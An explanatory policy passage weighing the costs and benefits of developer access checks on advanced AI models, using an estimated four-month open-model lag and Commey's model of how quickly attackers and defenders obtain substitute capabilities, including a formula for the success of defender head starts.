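A check can stop being useful much sooner if a comparable open model is released. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so someone refused by OpenAI or Anthropic may be able to download a substitute after that time.

Suppose a check costs $5 million to set up and $1 million a month to run, and prevents $3 million of harm a month until the open model appears. It breaks even after two and a half months. If the open model appears after four months, the check has a net benefit of $3 million, but if it appears after two, the check loses $1 million. A developer that reuses the system for its next model pays the set-up cost only once, so the later check can be worthwhile even if an open model appears sooner.

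An average lag is a rough guide to any one skill, because an open model might match a closed one at mathematics and still be much worse at hacking. But four months is short compared with the time it takes to admit users. Anthropic started its restricted release in April 2026 and opened its tiered programme for Mythos-class models in October. With a four-month lag, attackers would have had an equally capable open model in August, before most defenders could apply.

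In the baseline of Commey's model, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a restricted model sooner than ordinary defenders do. Attackers take 1.05 years on average, by theft, distillation or another route, and defenders take 1.43 years. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. After one year, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders have a substitute. If the two groups were the same size, more defenders than attackers would still lack the capability at that point, so an immediate open release would have given it to more defenders than sophisticated attackers who would otherwise have gone without.

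But release would also help opportunistic attackers, who have few ways to get a substitute. Commey finds that any of four policies can be best, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, depending on how much harm these attackers would do, how well defenders use the model and how much it matters that a released model can't be recalled. The case for access checks is strongest when opportunistic attackers are the main danger.

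A developer can also give selected defenders a head start before a public release. This helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success under Commey's assumptions is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

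An open rival model has much the same effect as a public release, so Epoch's estimate suggests a head start of four months. With Commey's baseline rate for attackers, defenders who need six months on average have a 42 per cent chance of finishing in time, compared with 78 per cent for those who need two months. If the slower group first spent two weeks waiting for approval, its chance would fall to 38 per cent.

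Each new closed model has abilities that open models lack for a time, and during that time its developer can check who uses them. But an attacker who needs only last year's abilities can use an open model. If the attacker runs it on rented chips, only the company renting them out can check who the attacker is. If the attacker already owns the hardware, no company can.
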